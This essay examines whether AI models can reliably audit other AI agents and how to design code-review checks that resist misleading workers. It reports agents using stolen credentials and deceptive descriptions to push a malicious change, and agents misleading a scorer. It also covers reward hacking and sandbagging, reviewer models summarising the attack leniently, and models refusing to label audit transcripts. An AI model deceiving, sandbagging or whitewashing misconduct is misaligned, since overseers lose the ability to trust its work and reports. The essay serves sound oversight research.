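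OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to the evidence. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on about 1,300 transcripts, which record the agents' actions and written reasoning. Most of the transcripts were very long, and three people couldn't read them all, so they gave most of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These analysis agents often managed other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages.

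GPT-5.6 Sol mostly reviewed a different model, not copies of itself. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the transcripts was a little higher, at 122 of the 1,196 in the largest set. The researchers couldn't use the internal model as a reviewer because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

Wijk and colleagues write that when GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed the attackers' transcripts, it would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reading about.

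In the researchers' main example, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive, and the researchers call its analysis substantially misleading.

A second analysis agent reviewed the same episode and was even more lenient, suggesting that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. It reasoned that the attacker had approval from "the board" (the message board where the agents were organising the attack) and might have believed it had the project owner's approval too. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers had approved the job.

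The second reviewer seems to have deferred to the other agents' standing, because it treated their approval as if they had the authority to give it. Or it may simply have misunderstood who the board was. Either way, another review by the same model made the account less accurate.

Many of the reviewers' other mistakes were unrelated to charity. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten results, of which only three to six were genuine. The researchers also worried that the summaries exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were.

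Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". He wrote on X that the analysis agents' work was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but each could read only a tiny fraction of the evidence.

The amount of text probably explains many of the errors, but it doesn't explain why a reviewer would describe a malicious act in the attacker's terms. The reviewer may do this because a transcript with an agent's reasoning is in effect a long account told entirely from the agent's point of view. The self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found is a less likely cause, since it arose when a model's own work appeared in its own turn, and most of these transcripts came from a different model.

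The evidence shows that the reviewers did a poor job, but not that they were complicit. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied, and they have no specific evidence that either reviewer of the malicious change understated the deception on purpose. But they aren't confident that they would have noticed a lie. This worried them more because instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt adds that they had no strong reason to expect the analysis agents to sabotage the investigation.

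The attackers wanted to mislead an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers, but the investigation doesn't establish that they intended to deceive the reviewers. It found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide anything from people, and it reports no attempt to mislead the models that later read the transcripts. However, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the searches for signs of deception, so these findings depend partly on the reviewer whose judgment is in doubt.

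One hurried investigation that relied mainly on one model is too little to support Albergotti's conclusion that using AI to counter AI was tested in the real world and fell short. Wijk and colleagues say that better prompts improved the results somewhat, and that they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. They checked the most important claims by hand as far as they could, and Greenblatt thinks they worked out the overall story. But they also believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors.

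The investigation also can't show whether a reviewer is more charitable to its own copies. The researchers don't report comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries of its own 122 transcripts with its summaries of the internal model's 1,074. That comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the two models may have behaved differently during the attack. A better test would be to give the same transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol and a model from another company, then compare both models' summaries with a careful human reading.

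### Auditors with an answer key

Model reviewers look much better in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). Hall and Thompson used MALT, a set of transcripts that METR compiled from frontier models working on its test tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour, so Hall and Thompson could check an auditor's verdicts against those labels. They reran GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had already tested as auditors, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

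The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, while wrongly flagging 5% of the transcripts that contained neither.

Some cases were easy. In one, OpenAI's o3 had rigged its own grading and described its plan in its reasoning, and every auditor flagged it. The sandbagging was also mostly artificial, because researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. These transcripts therefore resemble the work of a compromised worker more than the work of one with bad aims of its own.

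Whether catching 80% of cases is good enough depends on how common the misbehaviour is. Suppose a company audits 10,000 transcripts and 100 of them contain sandbagging. The auditor catches 80 and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms. Only about 14% of the 575 flagged transcripts contain sandbagging, and someone has to sort through them all. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real cases.

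Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If *p* is the true share of sandbagging transcripts, the share that the auditor flags is:

flagged share = 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of the transcripts, and solving the equation gives the correct answer of 1%. But when misbehaviour is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the company wrongly believed that rate was 4%, it would conclude that 2.3% of the transcripts contained sandbagging.

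These results don't contradict the experience with the Hugging Face transcripts, because the reviewers had different jobs. An auditor in Hall and Thompson's test had to decide whether one transcript contained a defined kind of misbehaviour, while GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out what hundreds of agents were doing together and describe it fairly. It was already clear that most of those agents had misbehaved, so a reviewer could find every relevant transcript and still mislead readers about what had happened. The choice of model also matters to the comparison. Two of the auditors were older or smaller models, and the best results come from the strongest, whereas the investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol.

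Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both models refused to label the transcripts. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's original wording so that the results would be comparable.

Hall and Thompson also ask whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company, and say they are only beginning to study this. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues address it, since they didn't compare a copy with another company's model on the same account. MALT would be a good place to start because it already has human labels. Each auditor could review transcripts from its own model and from the others, as the checkers in Jin and colleagues' study did with answers about medical images.

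## What makes a checker harder to mislead?

The simplest way to protect a checker from a misleading worker is to tell it to rely on its own judgement. Hussain and Nielbo found that such instructions work but also make a model reject correct help.

They measured two rates. *Resistance* is the share of a model's correct answers that it keeps when its peers assert a wrong one. *Receptivity* is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when its peers assert the right one. A model that ignored its peers would have perfect resistance and no receptivity.

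### The price of standing firm

Of the earlier prompts, reflection was the most effective. Weng and colleagues had proposed it as an instruction to double-check. Hussain and Nielbo added anchored reconsideration, which instructed the model to favour neither the majority's answer nor its own, and to change its answer only for a reason it could name. They also had models reason step by step before answering. The table shows how each method changed resistance and then receptivity, in percentage points, when four peers agreed.

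| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

Hussain and Nielbo tried five prompts that demanded an immediate answer. On each test, receptivity fell almost linearly as resistance rose. Anchored reconsideration fit this pattern too, although they had written it to favor neither resistance nor receptivity.

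Whether such a prompt is worth using depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Let *a* be the number of cases in which the checker is right and its peer is wrong, and *b* the number in which the checker is wrong and its peer is right. On MMLU, reflection changes the number of right answers by:

0.079*a* − 0.153*b*

This is positive only if *a* is more than about 1.9 times *b*. On SimpleQA, where models had been abandoning most of their right answers, the break-even ratio is 0.8.

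In a code review, the ratio can easily be too low. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes are defective and that every report calls its change sound. A checker working alone would catch 60 of the defects (*a*) and wrongly reject 90 of the 900 sound changes (*b*), a ratio of 0.67. If the MMLU figures carried over, reflection would catch about 5 more defects and cause about 14 more false alarms. That would still be worthwhile for a company that considers a missed defect more than three times as bad as a false alarm. Reflection would also be worthwhile if misleading workers were common. With 500 defective changes and the same error rates, *a* would be 300 and *b* only 50, a ratio of 6.

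### Why evidence can escape the trade

Evidence such as a calculation or a test can help a model judge when to trust its peers, because the result tends to be different when they are wrong. A prompt has the same wording whether they are right or wrong. If the model has only its own answer and theirs to go on, the prompt can make it favor one or the other, but can't help it judge when to do so.

Hu (2026) reaches a similar limit in a different way in *One Axis, No Brake*. Suppose a company lets a model revise its answers after hearing from peers, then tries to filter out the harmful revisions. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so identifying harmful revisions requires identifying which original answers were right. The filter can do no better than the model's own signals of correctness, such as its stated confidence or its internal activations.

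Those signals are only moderately good. Given one harmful and one beneficial revision, the best signals of correctness told them apart 64% to 89% of the time across six model families, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter tuned to catch about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier trained on the models' written reasons for changing their answers did no better than chance.

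*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* mostly used small models and multiple-choice questions, and the peers gave votes without arguments. In larger models too, a revision is harmful only when it replaces a right first answer, though these models might be better at knowing whether their answers are right. That relationship also doesn't limit what a checker can learn from outside the conversation.

Reasoning before answering was the only method in Hussain and Nielbo's study that avoided the tradeoff between resistance and receptivity, and only in the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer. In those subjects, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that mainly require recall, the changes were +0.9 and −1.3, neither of them significant. The models were less accurate in the first group (66% against 79%), so the benefit wasn't simply due to knowing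 those subjects better. Answers to GPQA's science questions can also be derived, but these models rarely completed the derivations, and a failed derivation gives a model no evidence against a peer's answer.

Hussain and Nielbo grouped the subjects after noticing the pattern, which weakens the result somewhat. But a rater who knew nothing about the study put 56 of the 57 subjects in the same groups.

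Qu and colleagues report much less encouraging results for reasoning. When all six peers were wrong, step-by-step reasoning cut the share of right answers that models abandoned from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made models less likely to accept a correction. Asking models to reflect after hearing from their peers cut harmful revisions to 41.2%, but it also cut helpful ones from 52.7% to 33.4%. After reflecting, models often just returned to their first answer.

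The order of events may explain part of the disagreement. Qu and colleagues' models wrote out their reasoning before they heard from anyone, and that reasoning stayed in the conversation when they answered again, so a model with a bad argument for a wrong answer could keep relying on it. Hussain and Nielbo's models had given no earlier answer. A checker with a fresh context is in the same position until it gives a verdict. If it then has to reconsider that verdict, its position is closer to that of Qu and colleagues' models. Qu and colleagues also used smaller models, which may have got more of the derivations wrong.

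### Five review practices and their tests

Besides rewording the checker's instructions, companies can change what information it gets, when it gets it, and what happens if it is unsure.

| Practice | What researchers tested it against | Deliberately misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before reading the account | Wrong answers that training had made convincing | Partly |
| Withholding the account | Misleading descriptions of code changes | Yes |
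| Evidence the checker can rerun or look up | Ordinary mistakes, and false statements planted in legal arguments | Partly |
| Weighting workers by track record | Weaker models' mistakes, and errors that a model inserted on request | Yes |
| Referring uncertain cases to a person | Ordinary mistakes | No |

In every test with misleading material, researchers had written the material, requested it, or trained a model to produce it. None of these tests involved a worker pursuing its own aims.

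### Judging before reading

A checker that starts from the worker's conclusion can end up judging only whether it looks plausible. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) shows how large this effect can be on school mathematics problems. A judge told to solve each problem and compare its result with the offered answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the offered one, even though the offered answer was visible in both cases.

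If the judge's answer is truly independent, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of false acceptance therefore has a ceiling:

false acceptance ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on the problems the worker got wrong

In Zhou's experiment, the ceiling was about 7%, so a rate of 71.9% means the judge was following the answer it had been shown when it wrote its supposedly separate solution.

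A reviewing copy may have a much higher ceiling because it tends to fail on the same problems as the worker. Zhou's workers had to answer without reasoning first and got only about a fifth of the problems right, so the judge could solve most of the problems they missed. In Jin and colleagues' study of medical images, by contrast, only 8.3% of second attempts at a failed question were right. At that accuracy the ceiling is about 92%, and committing to an answer first would offer almost no protection.

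An early verdict also needs some protection from what comes later. Qu and colleagues' models all committed to an answer before hearing from their peers, but still abandoned most of their right answers when the peers agreed on a wrong one. They had to answer again, whereas Zhou's judge had to compare two answers. A company can keep the checker's first verdict on record and treat any later change as a reason for another look.

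Telling a checker to disregard something it has already read is less reliable than not showing it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight judges gave lower scores because they had seen random scores presented as earlier evaluations. In a follow-up with GPT-4.1, a warning made the shift 7% larger and step-by-step reasoning made it 48% larger. Not showing the scores would have avoided the problem. Warnings did, however, help Yin and colleagues' judges with invented citations.

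A checker can list what a correct code change must achieve, since code has no single right answer to compare with the worker's. In the payment example, it might require that the three charges add up to the price, that a customer who cancels gets back what she paid, and that every routine that splits a price does so in the same way. The second and third requirements lead the checker to the refund file. However, the checker has to redo part of the job, and if the worker forgot about refunds, a copy of it may leave them off the list too.

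### Withholding the account

A more thorough measure is to withhold the worker's account from the checker. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that removing the descriptions of code changes restored all the relevant detections lost to misleading descriptions.

The benefit is much less clear for accidental errors. In Song's experiment with planted errors, a fresh session barely improved the review. Song also withheld the original request, so reviewers saw only the finished work. The two Gemini models scored two or three points higher on F1 without the request, and GPT-5.4 scored about the same. Song didn't test whether these differences were significant, and the pattern depends on how one counts failed sessions.

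*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows what a company can lose by giving its judges an incomplete record. Four judges looked for faults involving whether documents were current. When they had an incomplete record of the documents' status alongside the texts, they missed faults that they had caught from the texts alone. Rewording the entry in the record made no difference. Telling the judges that the record might be incomplete, or giving it a lower standing, restored most of the lost catches for GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude, but it also brought back the false alarms that the record had been preventing. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, although weighing the two case by case would have been better. With only 24 pairs of items, the experiment can't show small effects, but its main result looks very much like Hussain and Nielbo's trade-off.

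An honest report on the payment code might include information that the changed lines don't. It might state that the last instalment is a cent larger because the shop's owner asked for that. Without this explanation, a checker could reject a sound change because the instalments are unequal. The report might also mention that one test was already failing before the worker started, which would save the checker from investigating it. Most usefully, it might state that the worker never looked at refunds.

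A company can keep most of this by delaying the worker's account instead of discarding it. The checker first sees the owner's request and the code, reaches a verdict, and only then reads the account. The request should come directly from the owner, since a worker's summary of it is part of the worker's account.

Hiding who did the work has a smaller downside, because a model's name has no bearing on whether refunds are correct. It removes the labels that made Soffer and colleagues' models favour their own group. But the checker then can't take the worker's past performance into account, though the orchestrator could still use that information without passing it on.

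### Evidence the checker can rerun

A worker's account can be valuable if the checker can use it to decide where to look. When a report names a test and the command to run it, the checker can run the test itself instead of relying on the worker's honesty. The checker can test its own objections the same way.

A stricter reviewer isn't always better. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models rejected a lot of correct code when a single prompt asked them to judge whether the code met its requirements, explain their verdict and propose a fix. The paper proposes treating the fix as evidence, by running both the original and corrected code to see whether the correction makes a difference.

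Suppose the checker objects that the payment code will refund a cent too little, and proposes that the refund routine pay back the recorded charges. A short test places an order for $100.00, pays all three instalments, cancels the order and compares the refund with the amount paid. The worker's code refunds $99.99, while the proposed fix refunds the full $100.00. This confirms the objection without anyone having to decide whether the worker or the checker is more convincing. If the checker had instead objected that the last instalment was a cent too large, its proposed change would have brought back the original error, and a test that adds up the charges would have revealed it.

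The evidence for this practice comes mainly from ordinary mistakes, such as those that Zhang and colleagues' reviewers corrected by going back to source files. The closest test with deliberate falsehoods is Xie and colleagues' court scenario. Judges that could consult the official record rarely repeated a planted false statement, though the judges may have remembered some of the cases.

Running code takes time and a safe environment, and tests catch only the problems they check for. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong project had passed 225 tests. If the worker wrote the tests, they may omit the same things as its code, so the checker should be able to run tests that the worker didn't choose.

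### Track records

A checker that can't verify a claim may still know how reliable the worker has been. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a way of using such a record. In their early experiments, small models given the peers' history and current answers in one prompt made little use of the history. Accuracy usually changed little when the previously reliable peer gave a wrong answer and the previously unreliable one gave the right answer.

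They therefore split the task. The model first sees only earlier questions and each peer's answers to them, and writes a short profile of how reliable each peer is. It then gets the new question, the peers' answers to it and the profile, but not the earlier questions and answers. This prevents a persuasive new answer from influencing the model's assessment of the peer who gave it.

In the test with misleading peers, one peer was always right. The other three gave wrong answers, supported by reasoning that a model had edited on request to include small errors. The table shows accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro.

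| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | With peers and a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 98.9% |

When the peers were four ordinary models of different strengths, all doing their best, the profiles raised these three models' scores by about one point (one answer out of 90) or not at all.

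The gains with misleading peers depend on having a reliable peer to follow. A checker with only one worker has no alternative to follow, so it can use a record to decide how carefully to check, but not to find the right answer.

Trust based on past performance becomes a weakness when a reliable worker becomes unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues made the trusted peer wrong and an untrusted one right, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40%. They warn that reliable peers may later fail or become compromised. A good record would then make the checker less careful when the worker needs closer checking.

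It makes sense to use the record to increase scrutiny, but never to remove it. If the worker's model often overlooks code outside the file it is editing, the orchestrator can require a search of the whole code base for every change of this kind. If the record is good, the checker might skip a second reading, but it should still run the refund test.

### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A checker can pass some changes to a person instead of accepting or rejecting them all itself, if it has a reasonable way to choose which. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method called conformal prediction to make that choice.

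Three models discussed multiple-choice questions over four rounds and gave a probability for each option. The researchers averaged these probabilities, then used questions with known answers to find a cut-off low enough that the right option would clear it about 95% of the time. For a new question, they kept every option above the cut-off. If only one remained, the system acted on it. If several remained, it referred the question and those options to a person.

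The method guarantees that the right answer is among the remaining options at least 95% of the time on average, however badly the models estimate their own confidence. This holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. The average also includes questions that aren't decided automatically, so the automatic decisions may be right less than 95% of the time.

On 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro, the three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer 586 times and on the right answer 3,434 times. The method flagged 81.9% of these wrong answers, but also 31.9% of the right ones. A person checking the flagged answers would have had to read about 1,575, of which some 30% were wrong. About 4% of the unanimous answers that the method didn't flag were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

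The workload varied greatly by subject. In law, the models often gave the right option so little probability that the cut-off had dropped to 0.3% by the last round, and on average about seven of the ten options cleared it. When the system acted as soon as a single option remained, it still had to refer 93.8% of law questions. It referred very few mathematics questions, but flagged only 4 of the 35 cases in which the models agreed on a wrong answer.

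Wang and colleagues found that simpler rules did about as well. If every question where the top option's average probability was below 95% had been referred, that would have flagged 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones. A company that wants only a warning, without a list of plausible answers or a guarantee, could use that rule.

All the wrong answers in this study were honest mistakes. A misleading worker could break the assumption that new cases resemble old ones, because it can choose where its errors occur. Its stated confidence could also be misleading, so the decision to refer a case should depend on the checker's uncertainty, not the worker's.

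The person also needs a specific question. Recchia and colleagues' participants did no better than if they had agreed with GPT-4 every time, even after 20 minutes of research. A reviewer at the shop would probably learn little by asking "Is this change correct?", but the team in charge of refunds could say in a minute whether the refund routine also splits the price into three.

### The payment code under all five

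The order of these practices matters because some would undo others if the checker saw everything at once. The orchestrator first gives a reviewing copy the owner's request and the code, but not the worker's report or any information about who wrote the code. The copy lists what a correct change must achieve, inspects the code and records a verdict. It then reads the report, runs the tests mentioned there, and runs at least one test of its own. The orchestrator uses the worker model's track record to decide how widely the copy should search. Anything the copy can't settle goes to a person as a specific question.

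If the refund routine is in the next file, this procedure gives the checker several chances to find it, and the checker sees "tested and complete" too late to be put off looking. If the routine is in another team's repository, the checker still can't open it, but testing the running shop would reveal the missing cent, and asking the other team might too.

As long as the company wrote the refund test and runs it automatically, the test could stop the change even if the checker were complicit, because the result wouldn't depend on the checker.

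The full procedure would be excessive for a corrected spelling mistake. For a change that moves customers' money, a permanent test that every refund equals what the customer paid may be both the most useful part of the procedure and the easiest to carry out.
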